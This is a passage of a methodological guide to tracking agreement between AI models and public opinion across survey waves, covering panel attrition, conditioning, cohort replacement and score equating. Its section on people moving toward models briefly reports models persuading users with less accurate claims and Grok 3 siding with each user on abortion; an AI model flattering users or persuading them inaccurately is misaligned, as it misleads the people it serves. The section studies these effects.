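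| No both times | 39% | 20% |

The agreement score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the totals. But 7% of the first panel changed their answer, compared with 45% of the second.

A panel also measures the net change more precisely, since each person serves as their own comparison. With $n$ people in each wave, the standard error of the change is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2s^2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

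where $s^2$ is the variance of a single answer and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two answers, which is zero for separate samples. With 1,000 people and opinion evenly split, the standard error is 2.2 points for separate samples and 1.2 points for a panel with a correlation of 0.7.

Over time, though, a panel loses members and never adds people who come of age or immigrate after it starts. To address this, a rotating panel adds a refreshment sample of new recruits in each wave and retires the group that has been in the panel longest. The General Social Survey adopted this design (Smith and Son, 2010, *An Analysis of Panel Attrition and Panel Change*). From 2010, each round combined about 2,000 new people with a second interview of the previous round's recruits and a third and final interview of the group before that. The new recruits show what the public currently thinks, and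 the repeat interviews show whose views changed.

### Dropout

Of the 2,000 people who started the survey's first panel in 2006, 1,536 gave a second interview in 2008. Another 59 had died or no longer lived in an American household. The weighted response rate among those still eligible was 79.7%.

Smith and Son used 132 variables to compare the people who dropped out with those who stayed. The two groups differed significantly on 28, whether or not the comparison included the 59. On these 28, the affected group's share of the sample fell by only 1.6 points on average. The share of renters fell by 3.4 points and the share of people under 50 by 2.3. The largest shifts in opinion, of 3.2 and 3.6 points, were on two questions about whether the country spends too little on drug problems. People with extreme views were not consistently more likely to drop out.

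Those figures describe a single two-year gap in a well-funded survey, and other panels lose more respondents. In *Trends and transition dynamics of heated tobacco product use in Japan, 2015–2025*, between 62.5% and 75.6% of respondents returned from one annual wave to the next. Adults aged 18 to 24 made up 20.6% of the observations without a follow-up but 8.4% of those with one. Losses also accumulate, so a tracker that surveyed people every other month and kept 90% of them each time would have 53% left after a year.

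Weighting can restore the age balance, within the limits described in the previous section. In a panel, researchers also know how the dropouts answered before they left. If dropouts and stayers gave similar answers in wave 1, dropout is less of a worry, although the two groups' views may have diverged since.

### Does being interviewed change the answers?

Panel conditioning is the effect of earlier interviews on later answers. A question about a politician may prompt someone to read about that politician and form an opinion. Conditioning can also change what people report without changing what they think. They may become more candid as they come to trust the survey. They may also learn that answering "no" avoids follow-up questions, as NORC, which runs the General Social Survey, points out.

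Pew Research Center's *Measuring the Risks of Panel Conditioning in Survey Research* (2021) describes a randomised test on its American Trends Panel. After a survey about news in November 2019, Pew invited 10,855 members to six more surveys on the subject and another 1,000 members to none of them. In August 2020 it surveyed both groups, along with people who had just joined the panel.

Among members whom Pew had asked less often, 57% said they followed government and current affairs most of the time, compared with 50% of those it had asked more often. The frequency of questions made no significant difference to reports of discussing politics, but the figure was higher for new recruits than for members asked less often (24% against 18%). Pew thinks the lower figures reflect more honest answers, because people tend to exaggerate how closely they follow politics. That is plausible, but the experiment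 cannot rule out the possibility that respondents gave lower answers because they were tired.

Pew also compared panel members recruited in different years and found no effect on party identification in any of 20 comparisons. But long-serving members were about 4 to 7 points more likely than new recruits to report being registered to vote, perhaps because answering the surveys had prompted them to register. Pew chose the topics it considered most vulnerable to conditioning, so the effect is probably smaller on most opinion questions. It may be larger in a survey that asks about the same subject, such as AI, every two months.

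Comparing new recruits with long-serving members in the same wave is the standard way to estimate conditioning, because both groups have lived through the same events. The difficulty is that the long-serving members are the ones who didn't drop out. With three waves, a researcher can separate the two effects by looking at which new recruits go on to give a second interview:

$$\bar y_{\text{old}} - \bar y_{\text{new}} = \underbrace{(\bar y_{\text{old}} - \bar y_{\text{new, stay}})}_{\text{conditioning}} + \underbrace{(\bar y_{\text{new, stay}} - \bar y_{\text{new}})}_{\text{dropout}}$$

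Suppose 66% of people giving their second interview in wave 2 say yes, compared with 61% of new recruits. Some of the recruits drop out before wave 3, and 64% of those who remain had said yes in wave 2. Conditioning then accounts for 2 of the 5 points and dropout for 3, provided that similar kinds of people drop out of both groups. Halpern-Manners, Warren and Torche (2017), in *Panel Conditioning in the General Social Survey*, made this comparison using the 2006, 2008 and 2010 rounds and found convincing evidence of conditioning on at least some questions.

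Evidence from a panel without fresh samples is weaker. *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024*, which covers Austrian voters, tests whether people who had completed more of its 23 waves were more likely to fail an attention check, skip questions or give extreme answers. But people willing to complete 23 surveys may have been unusual from the start.

In a rotating panel, conditioning partly cancels out of the trend. If a third of each wave's respondents are new, a third are on their second interview and a third are on their third, the average amount of conditioning stays about the same from wave to wave. In a new panel, everyone is inexperienced in wave 1 and experienced in wave 2, so the full effect of conditioning appears as opinion change.

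### Random answers that look like movement

People also give different answers for no lasting reason. They misremember, misread the question or pick between two options that seem equally good. Smith and Son measured this with facts that could not have changed between the two interviews:

| Fact | Same answer in 2006 and 2008 |
|---|---|
| Gender | 99.1% |
| Religion in which the person grew up | 89.9% |
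| Which adults the person lived with at 16 | 87.7% |
| Whether the person voted in 2004 | 86.5% |
| Age when first child was born | 62.2% |
| Family's relative income at 16 | 59.6% |

The gender mismatches were data-entry errors. Most of the errors about a first child were off by one year. Some inconsistencies followed a pattern. People who had changed religion since age 16 gave the same account of their childhood religion 66.9% of the time, compared with 94.7% for those who had not.

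For a yes/no question, suppose everyone has a true answer but gives the wrong one with probability $e$, independently in each wave. Even if nobody changes their mind, the share who appear to switch is

$$2e(1-e)$$

An error rate of about 7% would produce the 13.5% of inconsistent answers about voting. At 10%, which is easy to imagine for an opinion question, 18% of people would appear to change their minds.

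Net change is less affected because errors in opposite directions largely cancel. With an error rate of $e$, the measured shift is $(1-2e)$ times the true one, so at a 7% error rate a real 10-point shift would appear as about 8.6 points. An imperfect grader shrinks measured change on the model's side in the same way. An agreement tracker can therefore use fairly noisy panel data, but it shouldn't count every changed answer as a change of opinion.

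Two waves cannot separate noise from real movement. Smith and Son note that three waves can, under certain assumptions. Real changes build up, so first and third answers should resemble each other less than answers from neighbouring waves do. Noise reduces the resemblance equally at any distance. If the noise is equally strong in every wave and each true opinion depends only on the one before, the reliability of the answers is

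$$\text{reliability} = \frac{r_{12}\, r_{23}}{r_{13}}$$

where $r_{12}$ is the correlation between a person's answers in waves 1 and 2, and so on. With correlations of 0.60 between neighbouring waves and 0.54 between the first and third, reliability is 0.67. True opinions then correlate at 0.54/0.67 = 0.81 over the whole period, which is much more stable than the raw answers suggest.

Kiley and Vaisey, in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, used three-wave panels to test two theories of how individuals change. If people actively update their beliefs, their second answer should predict their third better than their first does. If they instead fluctuate around settled dispositions, the first and second answers should predict the third equally well. Across 183 attitudes and behaviours in the General Social Survey from 2006 to 2014, the results were mixed but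 fitted the settled dispositions theory better.

### New generations and changed minds

Public opinion can move a long way even if few adults change their minds. As Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, puts it, discussions of public opinion often overlook the possibility that it "changes because publics change". His method splits a trend into cohort replacement, in which people born later take the place of those born earlier, and change within cohorts. It needs only repeated cross-sections. The first step is a regression of each person's answer on the survey year and their year of birth:

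$$y_i = b_0 + b_1\,\text{year}_i + b_2\,\text{birth year}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

The two parts of the change between the first and last surveys are then

$$\underbrace{b_1\,(T_2 - T_1)}_{\text{within cohorts}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \underbrace{b_2\,(\bar C_2 - \bar C_1)}_{\text{cohort replacement}}$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the survey years and $\bar C_1$ and $\bar C_2$ are the respondents' average years of birth.

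Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied this to 39,772 General Social Survey respondents. They tracked the share who said that sex between two adults of the same sex is "not wrong at all":

| Period | Total change | Within cohorts | Cohort replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–2018 | +47.0 | +27.2 | +17.4 |
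| 1973–1991 | +3.5 | −4.6 | +4.8 |
| 1991–2002 | +16.9 | +9.6 | +4.9 |
| 2002–2018 | +26.6 | +21.0 | +8.2 |

The figures are percentage points, and the two parts do not add up exactly to the total because the method fits straight lines to an uneven trend. Before 1991 opinion seemed almost static because the arrival of more accepting generations offset falling acceptance within existing ones. After that, both parts increased acceptance, and most of the rise came from change within cohorts.

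If a model had answered "not wrong at all" 60% of the time in both years, its agreement score on this question (with the other answers grouped together) would have risen from 52 in 1973, when 11.8% of the public gave that answer, to 98 in 2018, when 58.3% did.

Cohort replacement can count as either opinion change or pool change in an agreement tracker, depending on how the analyst groups people. If the groups are age bands, the difference between the 30-year-olds of 1973 and those of 2018 counts as opinion change, even when every wave is weighted to the same ages. If the groups are years of birth, cohort replacement counts as pool change. On this question it accounted for about 0.4 points of change a year, which hardly matters over two years but does matter over decades.

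Because age is the survey year minus the year of birth, a regression cannot estimate separate straight-line effects of all three, however much data it uses. As Kranjac and Wagmiller acknowledge, this method's estimates of cohort replacement and of change within cohorts therefore both include some effects of age. Morgan and Lee (2024), in *A Rolling Panel Model of Cohort, Period, and Aging Effects*, explain that neither repeated cross-sections nor conventional panels can separate the three effects, and propose a model suited to the General Social Survey's overlapping panels.

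The answer also depends on what the analyst measures. In *America's Liberal Social Climate and Trends*, Hout (2022) advises caution about fitting straight lines to trends and instead uses separate categories for survey years and birth cohorts. Cohorts differed more than survey years did for 195 of 283 variables, including the question about same-sex relations. This is compatible with Kranjac and Wagmiller's result, because Hout measures how much cohorts differ from one another, and any one survey includes people born many decades apart. Firebaugh's method measures only how far the average year of birth moved between surveys.

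### Old publics and new models

The paper by Liu, Kaneko and Chu that supplied DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt also compares models with public opinion in different periods. It uses the World Values Survey, which has questioned people around the world in seven waves since 1981. In the first part, Liu and colleagues compare different models with the same wave 7 responses. Each model predicts the response percentages for 144 questions, based on its "understanding of how humans may respond". The scores therefore measure how well models predict public opinion, not how they would answer the questions themselves.

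The paper reports full results for ten countries. With prompts in English and no country named, they include:

| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.799 | 0.847 | 0.883 |
| China | 0.782 | 0.815 | 0.835 |
| Vietnam | 0.802 | 0.818 | 0.811 |
| Average of all ten | 0.820 | 0.852 | 0.873 |

Because this is a replay, the 5-point rise from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5 comes from changes in the models. GPT-5 beat GPT-4 in every country except Vietnam. A replay doesn't show why the newer models did better. The procedure also differed slightly, since GPT-5 reasoned briefly before answering. The paper gives dated snapshots for the other two models but only an undated name for GPT-5.

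In the second part, Liu and colleagues hold the model fixed and vary the survey wave. They compare GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with waves 5, 6 and 7 (about 2005 to 2022) on the 75 suitable questions that appear in all three waves. Both models agree most with the latest wave, and their scores also vary least there. Because each model stays the same, the rise in agreement must come from differences in the human responses.

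The comparison covers only some countries. For each model, Liu and colleagues keep a country if the model's agreement with it is within 0.02 of the agreement between that country and the average of all countries' answers. If they had applied this filter separately to each wave, the set of countries could have changed over time and produced a trend by itself. The paper's appendix shows that they applied it once, to wave 7, which gives one fixed list per model:

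- **GPT-5:** Argentina, Hong Kong, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Uruguay.
- **DeepSeek-R1:** Australia, Germany, Hong Kong, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States.

The filter uses the same list of countries for every wave, but the paper does not state whether every listed country took part in all three waves. A country missing from one wave would still change the average.

Choosing countries by their wave 7 results can also make agreement look highest in that wave when nothing has changed. Suppose a model's true average agreement is 0.86 in every wave, but each country's score comes out 0.02 higher or lower at random each time. If researchers keep only the countries that scored 0.88 in wave 7, the average for that wave is 0.88, while the same countries average 0.86 in waves 5 and 6. The real filter is less one-sided, because it also excludes countries that a model matches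 much better than the benchmark does. But most countries fell below the benchmark, so the filter mainly removed poor matches. Repeating the analysis with every country surveyed in all three waves would show how much of the trend depends on this choice.

Liu and colleagues suggest that models fit recent opinion because the people who rate answers during training live in the present, and because the internet supplies more recent text. Their results are consistent with this but don't test it. A public that had drifted toward evenly spread answers would also come to agree more with a model that spreads its percentages evenly, whatever the model's age. A stronger test would ask whether newer models improve more on newer publics:

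$$\big[S(M_2, O_2) - S(M_1, O_2)\big] - \big[S(M_2, O_1) - S(M_1, O_1)\big] > 0$$

Here $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the older and newer models, and $O_1$ and $O_2$ are the public at the earlier and later dates. The calculation would require the same countries for both models, but the two lists above share only Hong Kong and Japan.

### When people move toward the model

So far the public and the model have changed independently, but people may also adopt opinions from the models they use. Metaxa and Engler cite a March 2026 poll in which 46% of Americans used AI to get news at least occasionally and 39% had used it to understand politics. In the week before the 2024 British election, 13% of eligible voters asked chatbots about it.

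In experiments, models have changed people's political opinions. In one series that Metaxa and Engler describe, AI-written messages on subjects such as tax policy and parental leave were as persuasive as messages by ordinary people. In another project, researchers tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues and found that the most persuasive models made many factual claims. Further training and prompting made models more persuasive but less accurate.

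Everyday chatbot use doesn't necessarily make people's opinions more alike. A chatbot that presents both sides may not shift its users' opinions in any direction. One that sides with each user, as Grok 3 tended to do on abortion in Timoneda's test, could make their opinions diverge. Metaxa and Engler also cite an analysis of Reddit's largest political forum that found wider ideological divisions, but less hostility, after ChatGPT's release.

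If users do move toward a model, the effect on the agreement score is easy to calculate. Suppose a share $u$ of the public uses the model, users start with the same opinions as everyone else, and they move a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward its answer. The gap between the model and the whole public becomes

$$(1 - u\lambda)\,|m - h|$$

Suppose 55% of people say yes to a question and the model says yes 80% of the time. If 40% of people use the model and their support moves a tenth of the way toward the model's, support among users rises to 57.5%, support in the whole public rises to 56%, and agreement rises from 75 to 76. The formula has the same form as the one for survey answers written by AI, so the totals would be identical if nobody changed their mind but the model wrote 4% of the answers. The overall score therefore cannot be used to distinguish a real change in opinion from contamination.

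To detect influence, a tracker has to compare users with non-users over time:

| Support for a policy | Wave 1 | Wave 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot users | 58% | 64% | +6 |
| Non-users | 52% | 55% | +3 |

Events that affected everyone can explain 3 points of the users' rise, and the chatbot may have caused the other 3. The table should follow the same people, grouped by their chatbot use in wave 1. If it grouped them by current use, new users with different opinions could create a difference even if nobody had changed their mind.

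Comparing users with non-users assumes that the two groups' opinions would otherwise have changed in parallel. That assumption can fail if users are younger or follow different media. It helps to include some questions on which the model scores higher than the public and some on which it scores lower. The model's influence should raise users' scores on the first kind and lower them on the second, whereas a general drift to the left or right would not follow that pattern. Non-users can also pick up the model's arguments from friends or news articles, which would make its influence look smaller than it is.

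Detecting small effects requires large samples. With 500 users and 500 non-users, opinion near an even split, and a correlation of 0.7 between a person's earlier and later answers, the 3-point difference has a standard error of 2.4 points. The smallest shift the tracker could reliably detect on one question is about 7 points. Scoring each question by whether users moved toward the model, then averaging over many questions, would help detect smaller shifts.

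The clearest test is an experiment. Researchers could ask a random half of a panel to discuss political questions with a chatbot for a month, then compare the two halves' opinions. Model updates offer a cheaper test. If an update moves a model's answer from 80% yes to 60%, and users' opinions then shift in the same direction relative to non-users', differences in who chooses to use chatbots are a less likely explanation, because the developer chose the date of the update. This test requires interviewing the same people shortly before and after the update and keeping a record of the old model's answers.

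## Common questions and score equating

In the running example, both topics appeared in both waves and only their weights changed. Most surveys also drop old questions and add new ones, so the overall scores of two waves are based on different sets of questions. The simplest remedy is to compare the waves only on the questions they share.

### Comparing shared questions

Suppose wave 1 has 40 questions and an agreement score of 80 points, while wave 2 has 50 questions and a score of 86. Twenty questions appear in both waves, and agreement on those rose from 78 to 79. The averages for the other questions follow from the totals:

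| Questions | Number | Wave 1 | Wave 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 20 | 78 | 79 |
| Dropped after wave 1 | 20 | 82 | unknown |
| New in wave 2 | 30 | unknown | 90.7 |
| All questions in the wave | 40, then 50 | 80 | 86 |

The overall score rose by 6 points, but agreement on the shared questions rose by only 1. It is tempting to call the other 5 points mix change. That would be right if agreement on the new questions had also risen by 1 point, from 89.7 to 90.7. But nobody asked those questions in wave 1. If agreement on them had been 84 at the time, wave 2's full set of questions would have scored

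$$\frac{20 \times 78 + 30 \times 84}{50} = 81.6$$

in wave 1. The same 50 questions would then have gained 4.4 points, leaving only 1.6 for the change of questions. Without any assumption about the new questions, their wave 1 agreement could have been anywhere from 0 to 100, and the gain on wave 2's questions anywhere from −5.2 to +54.8 points.

Running an old snapshot of the model on the new questions narrows this range. It gives the old model's agreement with the wave 2 public, so only its agreement with the wave 1 public is missing. By the triangle inequality, the two agreement scores cannot differ by more than the public's answers moved between waves. Suppose the old model scores 88 on the new questions against the wave 2 public, and other polls suggest that opinion on these subjects moved by at most 3 points. The missing wave 1 score is then between 85 and 91, and the gain on wave 2's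 questions is between 0.2 and 3.8 points. This range is still wide, but it rules out the 4.4.

Assuming that new questions behave like shared ones is risky because survey teams don't choose at random which questions to keep. They tend to keep questions on lasting subjects and add questions on current controversies, where opinion may be moving fastest. The 1-point rise on the shared questions is also uncertain if those questions are treated as a sample from a larger set. If changes in agreement have a standard deviation of 8 points across questions, the average over 20 questions has a standard error of 1.8 points.

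### What a long series costs

The set of shared questions shrinks as a series adds waves. Liu and colleagues compared models with three waves of the World Values Survey, which had 75 usable questions in common, while the latest wave alone had 144. They stopped at three waves because adding wave 4 would have left 48 shared questions, discarding two thirds of the latest wave's usable questions.

According to GESIS's *European Values Study*, the official trend files of the World Values Survey and its European counterpart used to contain almost every variable, but the newer files keep only questions that one or both surveys have repeated since the early 1980s.

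Some programmes retire questions so they can publish them. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests samples of American students, originally reported results question by question, with no overall score. *Future of NAEP Long-Term Trend Assessments* (Haertel, 2016) recounts that NAEP published about half of its mathematics questions after the first assessment in 1972–73, reused the rest in 1977–78, and then published about a third of the second set. A tracker of AI models has its own reason to keep questions unpublished, because published questions and results can end up in a model's training data.

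An alternative is to compare each wave with the next on whatever questions those two share, then add up the changes. This uses more of the data, but the errors accumulate. If each comparison has a standard error of 1.8 points and the errors are independent, the total over four comparisons has a standard error of 3.6 points. The total also doesn't describe any fixed set of questions. If agreement rose by 1 point on one set between waves 1 and 2, and by 2 points on another set between waves 2 and 3, there may be no question on which agreement rose by 3 points.

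Questions can also drop out for individual countries. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four language models with the World Values Survey in 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023. It placed each country on a two-dimensional map of cultural values built from ten survey indicators. For each country, it kept only the indicators that more than half of respondents had answered in every wave, which removed at least one indicator for nine countries. It scored the models on the same indicators.

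Daryani and colleagues kept the nine countries with gaps because the gaps mostly affected politically and morally sensitive questions in authoritarian, religious and post-conflict societies, whose changes were of most interest. As a result, two countries' positions may be based on different components, which makes comparisons between countries less secure than comparisons over time within one country. Models generally placed countries near their latest surveyed positions but captured only part of how far the countries had moved. A high agreement score in the latest wave therefore doesn't imply that a model can reproduce the trend.

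### Choosing anchor questions

A team that plans its common questions in advance doesn't have to rely on whichever ones happen to stay in use. Most of the practical advice comes from educational testing. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, recommends that the common questions form a "mini version" of the whole test, in both content and statistical properties.

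He shows why with two groups of students and two types of question. Group A answers 70% of type I questions and 80% of type II questions correctly, and for group B the percentages are reversed. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups score 75%. If three quarters of the anchor items are type I, group A scores 72.5% on the anchors and group B scores 77.5%, so group B looks better even though the two groups score the same on the balanced test.

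The measured effect of a model update can also depend on the mix of questions. Suppose an update raises agreement by 10 points on economic questions and lowers it by 10 on questions about religion. If the question set has equal numbers of each, the score doesn't change. If an anchor set has three economic questions for every religious one, the score rises by 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points.

Anchor questions also need a spread of agreement levels similar to that of the whole set. A question with agreement of 97 can rise by only 3 points, so anchors on which people and the model already agree would hide most improvements. If the anchors were only the worst mismatches, some would probably have scored badly by chance, and those would tend to improve in the next wave even without any real change.

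Common questions must keep the same wording and answer options. Daryani and colleagues used a question that asks people to choose up to five important qualities for children to learn at home. The list had ten qualities in waves 4 to 6 and eleven in wave 7. Someone who picks the new quality may have to leave out another, so support for "obedience" could fall even if nobody values it less. Common questions should also appear at about the same point in both versions of a test, as Kolen advises. The meaning of a question can change over the years even when its wording stays the same, so meaning has to be checked separately.

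A common rule in testing is that anchors should make up at least 20% of a test of 40 or more questions, though about 30 anchors may be enough for a very long test. The 20 shared questions in the example easily meet this standard, at 50% of the first set and 40% of the second, but they leave a standard error of 1.8 points on a change of 1 point. The rule is a minimum for making two tests comparable, and anyone tracking small changes needs to calculate the required number from the variation between their own questions. The example would need 64 anchors to reduce the standard error to 1 point.

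Kolen also suggests "double links", in which a new test shares one set of questions with one earlier test and another set with a different earlier test. Wave 3 of a tracker could reuse 20 questions from wave 1 and another 20 from wave 2. The team could then estimate the change since wave 1 either directly or through wave 2. If the two estimates differ by more than chance would explain, at least one set of anchors is unreliable.

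### When two scores are interchangeable

Comparing only the shared questions discards the answers to all the others. Equating keeps those answers and uses the shared questions, called anchors, to convert scores on one question set, or form, to the scale of another.

Score equating requires a score for each person, which here is that person's agreement with the model. One form, or set of questions, is "easier" than another if the same people would match the model more often on it. The same model snapshot answers both forms, so that differences between the questions aren't mistaken for changes in the model.

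Kolen describes three ways to collect the data, two of which require both forms to be in use at the same time. In a single-group design, the same people answer both forms, half of them in each order to balance out practice and fatigue. If they average 72 on form A and 77 on form B, form B is 5 points easier. In a random-groups design, each person is randomly assigned one form, so the difference between the two groups' averages again measures the difference in difficulty.

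In most trackers, different people answer a different form in each wave, with some questions in common. This is called the non-equivalent groups with anchor test (NEAT) design. In Kolen's example, group A averaged 72% on form 1 and group B averaged 77% on form 2. On the common questions, A averaged 65% and B averaged 75%. Group B was 10 points ahead on the common questions but only 5 ahead on the full forms, which suggests that form 2 is about 5 points harder, despite its higher average. Kolen warns that this greatly oversimplifies the procedure, and that a proper equating method might even find form 2 easier.

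Calling two scores interchangeable is a strong claim with several conditions:

- Both forms measure the same thing, with equal precision.
- The conversion works in both directions. If 70 on the new form becomes 68 on the old one, 68 on the old form has to become 70 on the new.
- The conversion is the same for every group of respondents.
- It makes no difference to a respondent which form they get. People with the same underlying agreement should have the same spread of possible scores on either form.

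Real tests meet these conditions only approximately. The psychometrician Frederic Lord proved that two forms can fully satisfy the last condition only if their scores contain no random error or if the forms are strictly parallel, in which case the scores need no conversion.

The first and third conditions are especially hard for opinion trackers to meet. Kolen stresses that equating adjusts for differences in difficulty but not for differences in content. Replacing a question about pensions with one about chatbots therefore does not produce an alternate form, though replacing it with another question about pensions may. A form with more questions on pensions may also be easier for older people and harder for younger ones. The analyst can check for this by calculating the conversion separately for each age group. If 70 on the new form corresponds to 69 for one group and 65 for another, no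 single conversion suits both.

When the content differs, the same calculations produce a link, which supports a weaker claim than equating does. Benton and Carroll (2025), in *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, explain that linked scores may be equally hard to achieve without representing the same knowledge and skills. Most comparisons between waves of an opinion tracker will be links.

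### Chained linear equating

Suppose the two waves produced these results, with all scores in percentages:

| | Form mean | Form SD | Anchor mean | Anchor SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 respondents, old form | 66 | 9 | 69 | 12 |
| Wave 2 respondents, new form | 70 | 10 | 72 | 12 |

SD (standard deviation) measures how widely respondents' scores vary. Average agreement rose by 4 points between the forms and by 3 points on the anchor questions, which both forms share.

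Chained linear equating converts a new-form score in two steps. The first uses wave 2 respondents to find the anchor score that lies the same number of standard deviations from the average:

$$v = 72 + \frac{12}{10}(x - 70)$$

Here $x$ is the score on the new form and $v$ the matching score on the anchors. The second step uses wave 1 respondents to convert the anchor score to an old-form score $y$:

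$$y = 66 + \frac{9}{12}(v - 69)$$

A new-form score of 70 is average in wave 2, so it matches an anchor score of 72, which is 3 points, or a quarter of a standard deviation, above the wave 1 anchor average. A quarter of a standard deviation on the old form is 2.25 points, so the equated score on that form is 68.25. Of the 4-point rise, 2.25 points are change in the respondents' agreement with the model, and the other 1.75 come from an easier form.

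Together the two steps give $y = 68.25 + 0.9\,(x - 70)$. A score of 60 on the new form becomes 59.25, and a score of 80 becomes 77.25. The new form is therefore 0.75 points easier for people who agree with the model relatively little and 2.75 points easier for people who agree with it a lot.

The calculation assumes that the relationship between the anchors and each form is the same for both waves of respondents. No one can check this directly, because wave 1 respondents never answered the new form and wave 2 respondents never answered the old one. Kolen acknowledges that no statistical procedure can make a completely appropriate adjustment when the groups differ.

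The assumption is harder to defend if the model also changed between the waves. An update that improved agreement on the anchors may not have improved it on the new questions, and equating would then misattribute part of the model change to the new form being harder. Running the old snapshot on the new form avoids this problem.

The 2.25 points also still combine pool change and opinion change, because equating removes only the effect of the questions.

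### Tucker and equipercentile methods

The Tucker method uses a regression to predict how wave 2 respondents would have scored on the old form. With a correlation of 0.8 between anchor scores and old-form scores, each extra anchor point adds 0.8 × 9/12 = 0.6 points to the predicted old-form score. The 3-point rise on the anchors gives a predicted old-form average of 67.8. Change accounts for 1.8 points, and the easier form for 2.2. The chained method uses 0.75 instead of 0.6, as if the correlation were perfect. The weaker the correlation between the anchors and the whole form, the more the two methods' results differ.

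Equipercentile equating matches scores by rank instead of by distance from the average. If scores in the example are bell-shaped, about 31% of wave 2 respondents score 65 or less on the new form and 31% score 66 or less on the anchors. In wave 1, about 40% scored 66 or less on the anchors and 40% scored 63.75 or less on the old form. A 65 on the new form therefore becomes 63.75 on the old form, as in the linear method. The two methods give different results when the distributions have different shapes, for instance when many people score near 100% on one form. Equipercentile equating can account for these differences in shape, but it needs more respondents because few people have very high or very low scores. Analysts usually smooth the distributions first.

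Benton and Carroll tested 69 methods on real data from 1,000 British and international exams. They divided each exam into two artificial forms, with shared questions making up 18 to 40% of a form. They then gave each method separate samples of 50 to 2,000 candidates per form and compared the results with the relationship among all candidates.

No method was best in every case. With 500 or more candidates and groups of similar ability, a smoothed version of equipercentile equating performed best. When ability differed, methods from item response theory, which place people and questions on a common underlying scale, did better. But many methods performed about equally well. Unsmoothed equipercentile equating and leaving the scores unadjusted were among the few that others consistently outperformed.

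For a tracker, this suggests that which reasonable method is used matters less than whether any adjustment is made. However, both forms in the study came from a single sitting of the same exam, so everyone saw the anchor questions on the same date, in the same layout and next to the same questions. This limitation matters more for surveys than for exams. A failure of American testing in the 1980s shows what can happen when these conditions differ.

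### The 1986 reading anomaly

NAEP tests about 100,000 American students aged 9, 13 and 17. In 1987, its staff compared the 1986 reading results with those from 1984, and the 9- and 17-year-olds appeared to have done far worse. In *Drop in Scores On Reading Test Baffles Experts* (Rothman, 1988), NAEP's executive director, Archie Lapointe, called the figures "unbelievable" and said that if they were true, the whole world would have noticed a reading problem.

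There were good reasons to doubt the declines in reading scores. Thirteen-year-olds had improved slightly, results in the other subjects looked normal, and neither commercial test publishers nor state officials had seen similar declines. NAEP postponed its report on reading trends, due in September 1987, and looked for a mistake.

The staff considered statistical errors, faulty sampling, the types of questions on the test, and even the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger, which happened on a day of testing and might have upset students. Lapointe said that all of these were "blind alleys". Beaton, Ferris and colleagues (1988), in *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly*, ruled out errors in sampling, scaling and quality control beyond reasonable doubt. But the assessment had changed in other ways since 1984, and they could not rule out that one or more of those changes had caused the drop.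 They also could not estimate their effect from the existing data, because no group of students had taken both versions of the test under comparable conditions.

The Education Department appointed its own panel of 15 experts, chaired by Edward Haertel of Stanford University. *NAEP's 'Anomaly' Blamed on Changes In Test's Design* (Rothman, 1988) reports that most members blamed the design and administration of the test. Students had taken it 22 days earlier in the year than in 1984 and had answered more questions about their backgrounds. The gap between strong and weak students had also widened, and the panel thought the changes might have particularly affected the weaker students.

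The majority also suspected that the 1984 scores had been unusually high. School reforms in 1983, such as stricter graduation requirements, might have temporarily increased dropouts. With fewer weak students left in school, the average for 17-year-olds would have risen even if nobody read any better. In an agreement tracker, the equivalent would be a pool change in the first wave that looked like a decline in the second.

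Jeanne Chall, who directed Harvard's reading laboratory, dissented in a separate paper, arguing that the declines were real and reflected changes in teaching. Schools had moved away from phonics, which teaches children to connect letters with sounds, and this might have harmed nine-year-olds who were already struggling. Haertel replied that curricula don't change fast enough to explain such a drop in two years. Chester Finn, the department's head of research, had also warned in January that something might have gone wrong "in reading, not the test".

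### The 1988 retest

To settle the question, NAEP held a parallel run in 1988, giving both the 1984 and the 1986 versions of the test to samples of students. If the samples are comparable, adding the difference between their scores to the apparent change corrects for the new version:

$$\underbrace{\big(S^{\text{new}}_{1986} - S^{\text{old}}_{1984}\big)}_{\text{apparent change}} + \underbrace{\big(S^{\text{old}}_{1988} - S^{\text{new}}_{1988}\big)}_{\text{effect of the version}}$$

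Here "old" is the 1984 version and "new" the 1986 one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that students averaged 70 on the old version in 1984 and 64 on the new one in 1986. In 1988, they averaged 70 on the old version and 65 on the new one. The new version therefore lowered scores by 5 points, which reduces the apparent 6-point fall between 1984 and 1986 to 1 point. This assumes that the new version lowered scores by the same amount in 1986 as in 1988.

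The real results, analyzed in full in *The Effect of Changes in the National Assessment* (Zwick, Beaton and colleagues, 1990), had much the same pattern. Rothman (1990) reports in *'Anomaly' in 1986 Reading Results Is Reconfirmed* that average reading proficiency fell slightly at all three ages between 1984 and 1986 and had returned to its 1984 level by 1988. The large drop probably arose because the 1986 test put questions from 1984 in a different context. Zwick (1992), in *Statistical and Psychometric Issues in the Measurement of Educational Achievement Trends*, also attributes the drop partly to changes in question order and context.

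The retest partly supports Chall, because the decline was real but much smaller than the original figures showed. The recovery by 1988 is also hard to reconcile with her explanation, because a lasting move away from phonics should have kept scores down. Zwick and colleagues wrote that the results "are not fully understood", and NAEP left the 1986 scores out of its trend report.

NAEP then split its work between two assessments. Kolen explains in *Issues in Phasing Out Trend NAEP* that the main assessment could keep changing with the curriculum, while a separate long-term assessment reused the same booklets and procedures. When NAEP updated the long-term assessment in 2004, it ran the old and new procedures side by side, and according to Haertel the results differed by just a few points.

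Zwick and colleagues also recommended using a new question to measure long-term trends only after it had appeared in two consecutive assessments. Their report summarizes the lesson as "When measuring change, do not change the measure," a line testing experts still repeat.

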